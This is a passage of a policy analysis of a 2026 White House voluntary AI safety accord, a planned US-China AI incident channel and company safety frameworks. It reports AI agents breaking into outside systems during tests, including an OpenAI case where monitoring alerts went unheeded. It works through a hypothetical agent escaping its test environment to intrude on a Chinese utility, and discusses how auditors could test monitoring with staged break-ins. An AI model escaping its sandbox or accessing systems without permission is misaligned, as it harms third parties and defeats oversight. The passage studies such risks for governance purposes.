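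The accord describes four layers of "controls and audits". First, a company's internal controls should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also keep the models from hacking. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

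The companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), says he would strike both words from a government agreement because nobody can prove such a statement false. A company that never hires an auditor, for example, can still believe that it should. By his reading, the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

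The accord's closing sentence is firmer, calling the controls and audits critical and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory with no auditor would struggle to show that it was keeping this commitment. But the commitment has no date, measure of quality or consequence for breaking it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text also names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

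### The December deadlines

On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted some deadlines. By 31 December 2026, they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Reuters took these terms from a White House statement. The statement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI and repeats the official reassurance about encryption. Even with these deadlines, the accord remains nonbinding, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

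The deadlines are in an odd order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply, and its board committee may review compliance with standards that are only a few days old. Announcing a process for controls also falls well short of having them. None of the published dates covers the auditor's first assessment, which outsiders would most like to see. Still, from January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, which was not possible under the September text.

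### A test from foreign investment

Connor Martin, formerly of CFIUS, judges the accord by the standard that committee must apply. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American businesses and can allow a risky one on conditions. By law, the conditions must be effective at reducing the risk, and officials must be able to verify that the company has complied, keep monitoring it, and enforce the conditions if it breaks them.

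According to Mondaq's *What CFIUS's 2025 Annual Report Means For Cross-Border Transactions*, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025. Officials made 40 site visits that year, during which they interviewed executives and ordinary staff, inspected records and systems, and verified access controls.

**Internal controls.** The most testable phrase in the accord is that models should "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", since one break-in shows that a company has failed. The other language on internal controls is vaguer. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, points out that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Monitoring is also not effective by itself.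 After the first alert in June, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test. A useful standard would specify who has to stop a run after an alert, and how quickly.

An internal team might have caught that mistake if it had the authority to overrule the people running the test. The accord does not give the team that authority or require it to be separate from managers who want the model finished. A log of when each alert arrived and when somebody resolved it would make the team's work easy to verify. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the first alert and the one that led the company to investigate its agents. But outsiders would learn of such a delay only if the company or its auditor told them.

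**The external auditor.** The accord lets a company hire an external "auditor or evaluator". An auditor usually examines records and interviews staff to see whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator tests the model. Either one assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended, so a company that sets itself low goals can pass. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler 2026, Brookings Institution) makes the same criticism, that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

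An auditor also needs a method that can detect rare break-ins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent run in 100,000 involves a break-in. An auditor who reads 1,000 runs chosen at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. It would be better to stage harmless break-ins without warning the monitoring staff and count how many they catch. If they catch all 30, the auditor can be 95% confident that the monitoring misses fewer than about one in ten break-ins of that kind. Repeating this test every few months would make the control both verifiable and monitorable, but no company has to permit it.

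Auditors themselves want stricter rules. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services, and the summary of her article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar appeal, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Established firms would profit from rules that kept cheaper competitors out, but the problem can still be real. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the same clients. The accord provides no such inspector for AI auditors.

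Directors on the board committee can demand repairs that an internal team cannot, and a committee that has received a written warning will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. Its independence is less certain, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors he disagrees with. The accord does not define "independent" or require the committee to tell anyone outside the company what it learned.

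Enforcement is the weakest part of all four layers. CFIUS has leverage because investors want their deals approved, whereas a company that ignores the accord loses no approval. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI projects at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to work on AI policy at Google, identifies one possible remedy in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers.

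That theory fits "committed to doing this" much better than "we believe". The FTC would also have to discover that a company had broken its promise, which is hard if the audits stay private. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is a vice-chair of the task force implementing the accord, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His two jobs may give him better information about the companies, but they also give him a stake in the accord appearing to succeed.

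Private lawsuits could add some pressure. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the day of the signing. If a company adopts written standards in January and ignores them, a plaintiff can cite them as evidence of carelessness. A cautious company lawyer might therefore keep the standards vague.

### The case for voluntary terms

The administration argues that binding rules would slow American companies and weaken them against foreign competitors. It has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, and Trump prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against smaller rivals, since Google can easily afford an audit that would be a serious expense for a start-up. The National Law Review also warns that the technology could soon make rules obsolete if they prescribe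 every technical safeguard.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions open. Mehta expects companies to have their own reasons to comply, because people are sceptical of AI and companies need their trust to sell it. He also thinks that many of the people who work with unreleased models are worried by what they see.

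The argument about speed is good, because the companies' first deadline falls 93 days after the signing and legislatures seldom move that fast. The argument about competitiveness is less convincing, because the companies have said they will do these things anyway. If they mean it, a legal duty to hire an auditor would add little beyond paperwork and legal risk, so if the duty would be a heavy burden, they were probably planning to do less than they agreed to. A law could spare start-ups by exempting companies below a certain size.

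Connor Martin's main objection is that the accord doesn't change commercial incentives. He argues that a company will move money and computing power from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much. He cites Anthropic's leaked stock-market filing, which showed a 2025 operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position has to keep growing, and controls that delay a release are expensive. The need to keep customers' trust may push companies toward safety, as Mehta hopes, but customers can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

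### How companies kept earlier promises

Companies have signed similar documents before, and researchers have checked what followed.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul summit, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Eight commitments, including tests before release, protection of model weights and public reporting | A published safety framework, and no development or deployment of a model whose risks exceed its thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits |
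| Role of outsiders | Red teaming by outside experts | Companies explain what role outsiders have, if any | External auditor or evaluator |
| Deadline | None for most commitments | February 2025 for the framework | None at first; dates added in December |
| Legal penalty | None | None | None |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, scored all 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. The average score was about half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores rest on public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also get zero. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how much an outsider could confirm, but a poor measure of security.

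The Seoul commitments had a clearer deadline. By March 2025, a month after that deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. They included all six that later signed the accord, although xAI's framework was still a draft. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. This is a demanding comparison for a young industry, and it rates what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the scores suggest that publishing a framework on time is weak evidence of its quality.

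Companies seem to keep a promise more reliably when outsiders can see whether they have kept it and when keeping it requires little of them. There are exceptions, such as Google's failure to publish reports on all its significant new models. If the pattern holds, most signatories will probably meet the December and January deadlines, because hiring an auditor and holding a meeting are visible and require little. The studies give much less reason to expect that the auditors will see everything they need.

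### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had proposed stronger measures in an essay on slowing the pace of AI development. He called for laws requiring every American frontier developer to be transparent, submit to outside audits and accept permanent embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with continuing access to its systems. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators without waiting for a law, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk posted that "Dario is right" without making the same commitment.

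An embedded evaluator might have helped at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research arrived only after the attack. Someone working there in June could have seen the first alert and asked why the test was continuing. A permanent evaluator would also know the staff and systems before anything went wrong.

Familiarity can also weaken an evaluator's independence. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and critics have long worried that the examiners come to see things as the bankers do. Bank examiners have legal authority, but an AI evaluator who depends on an invitation needs to know who pays, whether the company can end the arrangement after a bad report, and whether the evaluator may warn the government or a victim without permission.

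Little is publicly known about what Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September. Mehta described the accord as putting an independent evaluator inside the company, but it calls only for a "partner" outside the company. The December deadlines cover auditors but not embedded evaluators. The companies could therefore meet every deadline without keeping their earlier, more ambitious promise to embed evaluators.

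### Audits required by law

Tam reports in *United States*, a guide to new AI laws from the law firm Baker McKenzie, that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires companies to undergo annual independent compliance audits beginning in 2028. Companies must continue these audits even if the public loses interest. The accord's deadlines come more than a year earlier, so its voluntary audits could help companies prepare for the mandatory ones.

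A compliance audit can show that a company followed the required procedures without showing that the procedures caught anything dangerous. The result also depends on the auditor, a problem that two California bills address. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage developers to take part, but it might also lead them to look for the most lenient certifier. Under AB 1405, a more modest bill also introduced in 2025, AI auditors would enrol with the state, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct.

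The Illinois and California approaches work best together. If audits are compulsory but there are no rules for auditors, developers may choose the cheapest and least curious one, while rules for auditors achieve little if developers don't have to hire one. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits nationally, but none has become law. The EU can already enforce its own rules on general-purpose models. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

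### What a foreign government can learn

The accord's stated purpose is to give confidence to each company, its customers and the public. It does not mention other governments, and each company's audit results go to a committee of its own board. A Chinese or British official can read the accord, note the auditors' names if the companies publish them, and see whether the companies miss deadlines, but cannot learn from any of this whether a model failed a test.

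A passed audit may give such an official little evidence that a company's controls are good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. If 95% of companies with good controls would pass, but so would 80% of those with poor ones because they set their own terms, a pass should raise her estimate only to 54%. If a stricter audit passed just 20% of the companies with poor controls, a pass should raise it to 83%. An official who cannot see how strict the audit was has no way to choose between the two estimates.

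This matters to rivals deciding whether to slow down themselves. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, since restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The accord has no brake that a foreign state could see the United States apply. Signing it also reveals little about a company's intentions, because a company that plans to ignore the accord can sign as easily as one that plans to comply.

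Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the administration had not published its framework for testing models, and that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might not be allowed to reassure Beijing or London by sharing its model with them.

Companies could still make the accord more useful abroad without publishing anything dangerous. They could name their auditors, describe what the auditors could and could not see, and report how many staged break-ins the monitoring missed. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The companies could also give the full reports to a foreign testing body such as UK AISI, which already handles unreleased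 models. That would help most with allies, since China would have to trust a US ally's agency.

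## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents four days before American AI companies signed the White House accord. The accord gave foreign governments little to check, but a working line between the United States and China would let each ask the other about a particular event. By early December 2026, the two governments had announced the line but had not said publicly who would answer it or what they would report on it.

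### What the two governments agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise was easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a computer decide, and neither offered a way to verify it. But it was precise, and both governments put it in writing. Their officials had also discussed AI in Geneva that May, but no second round of talks took place before Biden left office.

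The Trump administration's proposal was more practical. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two sides did not discuss export controls on chips. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, so the people who launched the AI dialogue were largely trade negotiators. Xi was in Washington later that week, and the two governments had a deal by the end of his visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's version of it.

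| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the usual term for AI. This small disagreement could matter on an alert line. A Chinese duty officer who was warned of an "SI incident" and took "super intelligence" in its usual sense might imagine something much worse than the actual problem, such as a badly supervised chatbot.

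At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter suggested to Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the arrangement reflected America's narrow interest in safety and alerts more than China's broader approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that China was willing to continue such dialogues with the United States, but repeated its view that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

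Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would extend the dialogue well beyond emergency calls to work that CAISI does in the United States. His only comment on the channel itself was that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

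Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account doesn't mention the channel for AI incidents. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. The White House had not yet published its own summary when Head Topics covered the meeting in *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

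Bessent made the most specific claim. He told CNBC that the presidents agreed that people should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. This covers far more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contained it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A commander could take part by approving a whole operation in advance or by approving each strike, and a rival would mainly want to know which.

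### Whether the channel works yet

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the November exchange for the 27th and were preparing it through their trade consultations, which He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, leads with Bessent. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, still described the exchange as due. By early December neither government appeared to have confirmed that it took place. They may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was hardly a substitute, since the governments had announced a separate dialogue.

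There is also no public sign that the channel operates. Neither side has named an office, published a procedure or mentioned a test message. By the start of December 2026, about ten weeks had passed since the Washington summit. The Washington-Moscow hotline began working ten weeks after the US and Soviet governments signed their agreement in 1963, but that agreement specified the cable route, equipment and languages, so engineers knew what to build, while the September statements contain one sentence about the channel.

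### The nuclear centres of 1987

People proposing details of the channel most often point to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Washington and Moscow agreed to create them in September 1987 and opened them the following year. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Defence Ministry. Staff are on duty around the clock to exchange written notices over a secure link. They don't negotiate, and leaders use the hotline to talk to each other.

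A typical notice concerns a missile test. Under a 1988 US-Soviet agreement, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. The format is fixed, so the sender cannot easily leave out something important and the recipient can find the date without waiting for a full translation. When the missile appears on radar, the other side's officers compare it with the notice, which helps them spot an unannounced launch or one in the wrong direction.

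Most of the messages were routine. Under New START, the arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notices in 12 years, or nearly six a day, many of them about moving missiles between bases. This kept the equipment working and the staff in practice. It also meant that a message was not in itself a sign of crisis, which makes it easier for a nervous official to send one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the same case for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing in *Before the first AI crisis*.

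The centres have already handled something close to an AI incident. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their use to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 Washington reportedly used the link to complain about Russian interference in the presidential election. Moscow received the complaint and continued to deny responsibility. A reliable link can get a question to the right office quickly, but it can't guarantee an honest answer.

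### What does not carry over

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects to the comparison mainly because the centres were designed for governments to report on their own actions. An air force knows when it will launch a missile because it gives the order, but the US government may not know that an American company's agent has entered a foreign network. Companies share information about their models largely by choice, and some of the 2026 intrusions came to light only because developers reported them.

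Al-Sayed goes a little too far in concluding that a similar AI channel would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. The victim's government can start the conversation, as the Hugging Face attack suggests, since the victim noticed it before the developer did. Washington could then ask the leading companies to search their records, even without a new law. But it would be relying on their goodwill during a crisis, when their lawyers would be advising them to say little. Al-Sayed is more convincing when she warns that a state-to-state arrangement may hide the developer's responsibility. If two governments settle an intrusion privately, the public may never learn which company's agent carried it out.

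The nuclear notices also depended on treaties that specified what each side had to report, and the AI channel has no such treaty. A government can announce a missile test beforehand, but nobody can give 24 hours' notice of an accident. Radar and satellites let each side check many of the nuclear notices, but Beijing has no comparable way to check a statement about an American company's training run.

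Al-Sayed still sees a benefit in the fixed format. To design the form, officials would have to decide what counts as an incident, which facts matter and who can supply them. She thinks this might lead to wider rules. It would certainly expose the gaps.

### A hypothetical intrusion

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would assure the other that an intrusion into sensitive infrastructure by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. In a hypothetical case, an American company is training an agent to find weaknesses in industrial software. On a Friday evening in Washington, a fault in the test environment lets the agent reach the internet. It finds an electricity company in a Chinese province that uses the same software, enters a maintenance server, copies some passwords and maps the control network,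 but damages nothing.

It is Saturday morning at the Chinese electricity company. Its security staff see that an intruder has connected from a rented server in a third country, used stolen passwords and shown an interest in the controls. The US government has for years accused Chinese state hackers of entering American utilities this way to prepare for wartime sabotage. Chinese investigators would have good reason to suspect the Americans of the same, and the lack of damage would not reassure them, because an intruder preparing for a future war would also avoid causing damage.

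If the Chinese side notices an incident first, Beijing can use the channel to ask Washington about it. The request has to include something a company can look for in its logs, such as the server's address and the time of the connection. Washington could ask half a dozen leading developers in one evening, provided each has someone on duty who can search the logs. It could not ask the thousands of businesses that run agents on those developers' models that quickly, although the developers might be able to search on their behalf.

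If the American company notices first, it has to tell someone before it understands what happened. A workable sequence might look like this.

| Time since the company first suspects an intrusion | What the company provides | What Washington can tell Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The system entered, the address the agent used, whether the agent is still running, a contact on duty | A private company's agent may be in this system, and the company is trying to stop it |
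| 24 hours | Times of entry and exit, passwords copied, the flaw used, other systems touched | The agent has stopped, and the utility should change these passwords and repair this flaw |
| 7 days | Relevant logs, the agent's instructions, the reason nobody stopped it sooner | How the intrusion began and what the company has changed |

One hour is far shorter than any deadline in the American state laws, but the first row contains only what an engineer dealing with the problem should already have. The second row is more awkward because the NSA would like to know about a flaw in a Chinese power company's network, and a company that reports one to Washington alone may be giving American spies a way in. The company should therefore send the repair details to the utility, or to China's national computer emergency team, at the same time as it tells its own government. Its lawyers would first want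 to know whether export rules allow that, so the government needs to settle the question in advance.

Washington then has to decide what it can truthfully say. It can safely attribute the intrusion to a company's AI agent once the logs match. Denying government involvement is harder, because the official on the line would need an answer from every agency that breaks into foreign networks, and those agencies seldom discuss their work. And if Washington denied every intrusion that its agencies had not carried out, its first refusal to answer would amount to a confession. It would do better to identify companies' accidents when it can and say nothing about the rest.

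Beijing would have several reasons to doubt even a true account. A government caught spying would also call it an accident. The NSA helps test American models, sometimes without their safeguards, and some developers sell to the Pentagon. An American warning would therefore be much more credible if it came before China found the intrusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese officials see a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. If they have already found it, Washington might claim an accident 90% of the time whether or not it was one, and the claim would leave their estimate at 30%. But a spy service would rarely warn its target about an operation nobody had noticed. If it did so in 2% of cases, and companies gave such a warning after half of real accidents, a warning before discovery would lower the estimate to less than 2%. Chinese officials might still wonder whether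 the Americans were sacrificing a small operation to protect a larger one.

An agent could end up somewhere worse than a power company's network. Al-Sayed worries about networks that carry both ordinary traffic and military or nuclear communications. She notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. An agent looking for test answers would not recognize that it had entered such a network, and the officers watching it would have only minutes or hours to interpret its actions.

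### What to report, and who should answer

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told the French news agency AFP that the channel's value depends on whether its text defines an "incident", and suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as candidates. The invented case suggests a fairly narrow definition, in which an AI system developed or run in one country enters or disrupts an important system in the other without permission. The definition should not depend on damage or intent, because the purpose of the call is to establish intent before anyone has done any damage. Suspicion should be enough to justify a call, since confirming an incident might take a week.

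Wu's other two examples, model theft and a market crash, fit the channel less well. If one government accuses the other of stealing a model, the complaint can wait for normal working hours. A theft by criminals who could use the model against both countries would be an exception. Financial regulators have their own contacts for a market crash. The channel should also exclude ordinary crime, because swindlers in both countries use chatbots every day and their cases would make the urgent ones hard to notice.

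A definition this narrow might produce only a few messages a year, and a line that nobody uses deteriorates. The two sides could add routine, low-sensitivity messages, such as a weekly test, updates to the contact list, or notice that a company has fixed a fault behind an earlier incident. These messages would reveal little, and they would quickly show if one side had stopped reading.

Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He can agree to create a channel, but they cannot monitor it day and night themselves. The State Department's nuclear centre would be a sensible place for the American end because it already has round-the-clock staff and secure equipment. It would need an engineer who can read an agent's logs, a current list of duty officers at the AI companies, and a way to reach the intelligence agencies. China's national computer emergency team has the technical knowledge, but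 the officials with authority over the army and the security services work elsewhere. Whoever answers in Beijing must be allowed to reply "we are looking into it" without waiting for a superior's approval. Otherwise, US officials would hear nothing for the first hours and might interpret the silence as guilt or anger.

An agent from a Chinese company could just as easily enter an American utility, but the channel might work less well in that case. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can run them on their own computers, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. The developer then has no logs to search. Beijing could truthfully reply that it does not know who ran the model, but American officials would find it hard to tell whether that was true.

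### The Chinese ship

A different kind of mistake came to light in September 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays CNN's reporting that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model that spring to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the vessel by force.

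No company's incident report would have caught this error, because the model did not break into anything and chatbots give people wrong answers every day. If the analyst was working on a classified network, the developer may have had no way to see the exchange. The understanding that Bessent described would not have prevented the error either, because people were already involved, with an analyst asking for the report and officers acting on it.

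Biddle's headline probably overstates how close the two countries came to war. American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when the US Navy followed a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, believing it was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, though. A language model can also produce a fluent, well-organised but wrong report in minutes, with little sign of which parts have evidence behind them. The most useful safeguard is for a second analyst within the military to trace each important claim to the original intelligence before anyone plans to use force.

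Contacts between the two armed forces, which have been more active than the AI channel, could provide a second check. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group on the subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month naval officers met in Shanghai to review a year of encounters at sea and in the air, Global Times (2026) reports. The memorandum has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

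Neither newspaper's account of the military talks mentions AI. It would be a natural topic to add, since officers could discuss how each side checks AI-written intelligence without revealing any of that intelligence. They are much less likely to admit specific errors. A commander who believes a ship is carrying nuclear components may also not want to call the ship's owners, in case the crew throws the evidence overboard.

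### Objections to the channel

China cancelled several sets of military talks with the US, including naval safety meetings, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Most did not resume until after a summit in November 2023. China refused to talk as a way to punish Washington, and it could suspend an AI channel for the same reason. It would be most likely to do so during a dispute over Taiwan, when misreading an intrusion would also be most dangerous.

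The United States and China are talking more now, but that is little evidence of how China would behave in the next crisis. Russia's record is more encouraging. When it suspended New START in 2023, it stopped most of the treaty's notifications but said it would keep giving warning of missile launches. Those warnings protected Russia too, and they were routine enough that continuing them did not look like a concession. An AI channel run by technicians has a better chance of surviving a similar breakdown than one that depends on meetings between ministers.

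Export controls are a more immediate problem. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, rented foreign data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The week before the announcement, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports.

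Rivals can compete over chips and still warn each other about accidents. The presidents met on the day the rules took effect, and China has not retaliated so far. But the AI dialogue shares its leaders and preparations with the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, either side might drop the dialogue as well, which is another argument for giving the channel to an office that does not handle tariffs.

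American critics can also object that China would learn too much. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers, and an exchange of methods for testing advanced AI could help them improve those models. The objection is stronger against that exchange than against the alert line. An incident notice would contain addresses, times and stolen passwords, most of which the victim could find in its own records. It would also reveal that an American model had managed the intrusion, but by then the Chinese utility would have the evidence.

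Both sides would certainly try to use the line to gather intelligence. A question reveals what the sender has detected, and perhaps how. Beijing could ask about every suspicious connection in China and study which ones Washington declined to explain. The policy of identifying only companies' accidents would limit what Beijing learned, and either side could ignore a flood of vague questions. The remaining risk is probably acceptable, since each side already spends heavily on finding out what the other can detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow such discussions. If he is right, American support for the channel may weaken when Chinese models catch up.

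### Unofficial talks that include companies

The engineers who would have to explain an incident work for companies, and the official dialogue has announced no role for those companies. They have met Chinese experts mainly through unofficial Track 2 talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had taken part in two private meetings with Chinese specialists in Geneva in 2023. A mediation organisation convened the meetings with the governments' knowledge. The participants discussed AI risks and safety research but published no agreement.

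Other unofficial talks are better documented. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars to discuss AI and national security, and have produced a shared glossary of AI terms. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, American companies' agents came close to crossing that line, which shows that scientists' statements do little to bind developers.

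The unofficial talks may have influenced the nuclear promise of 2024, since participants had discussed AI and nuclear command for years beforehand. Their influence is hard to judge because both governments had their own reasons to make the promise. The glossary is more clearly useful because the two governments cannot agree on what to call the technology. In October 2026, experts at a Brookings event were still discussing how to make the official dialogue practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

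Track 1.5 talks, which mix officials with outsiders, would suit the next step better. Officials from both countries could rehearse an intrusion like the one above with engineers from an American and a Chinese developer, using invented logs so that the exercise requires no secrets. The rehearsal would measure how many hours pass between the question "is this yours?" and an answer that the other side can check, a figure neither government has today.

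## Companies in international rule-making: the UN, the summits and the European code

Talks between Washington and Beijing exclude almost every other government and give companies no official role. Companies already influence wider rule-making, often because they act first. A norm can begin as a practice at a few firms. Governments then endorse it, standards bodies define it, and eventually a law may require it. More people can rely on the practice after each step, but its content may also change.

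### From company policy to European law

The frontier safety framework, a company's own rules for judging and limiting dangerous capabilities, has followed most of this route. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) list twelve such frameworks and date eight of them to 2025. Governments had helped prompt these through the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish frameworks by February of that year. All twelve treat misuse, whether for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons, as a priority.

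The EU then gave the practice legal force. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It leaves open most of the method for assessing and reducing the risks, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Until a European technical standard exists, a company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act.

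The code's safety chapter adopts nearly all of the company framework. A signatory must define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one its model has not reached. It must also explain which safeguards each tier needs and estimate when it will reach the next tier. The chapter covers cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

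| | Company's own policy | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
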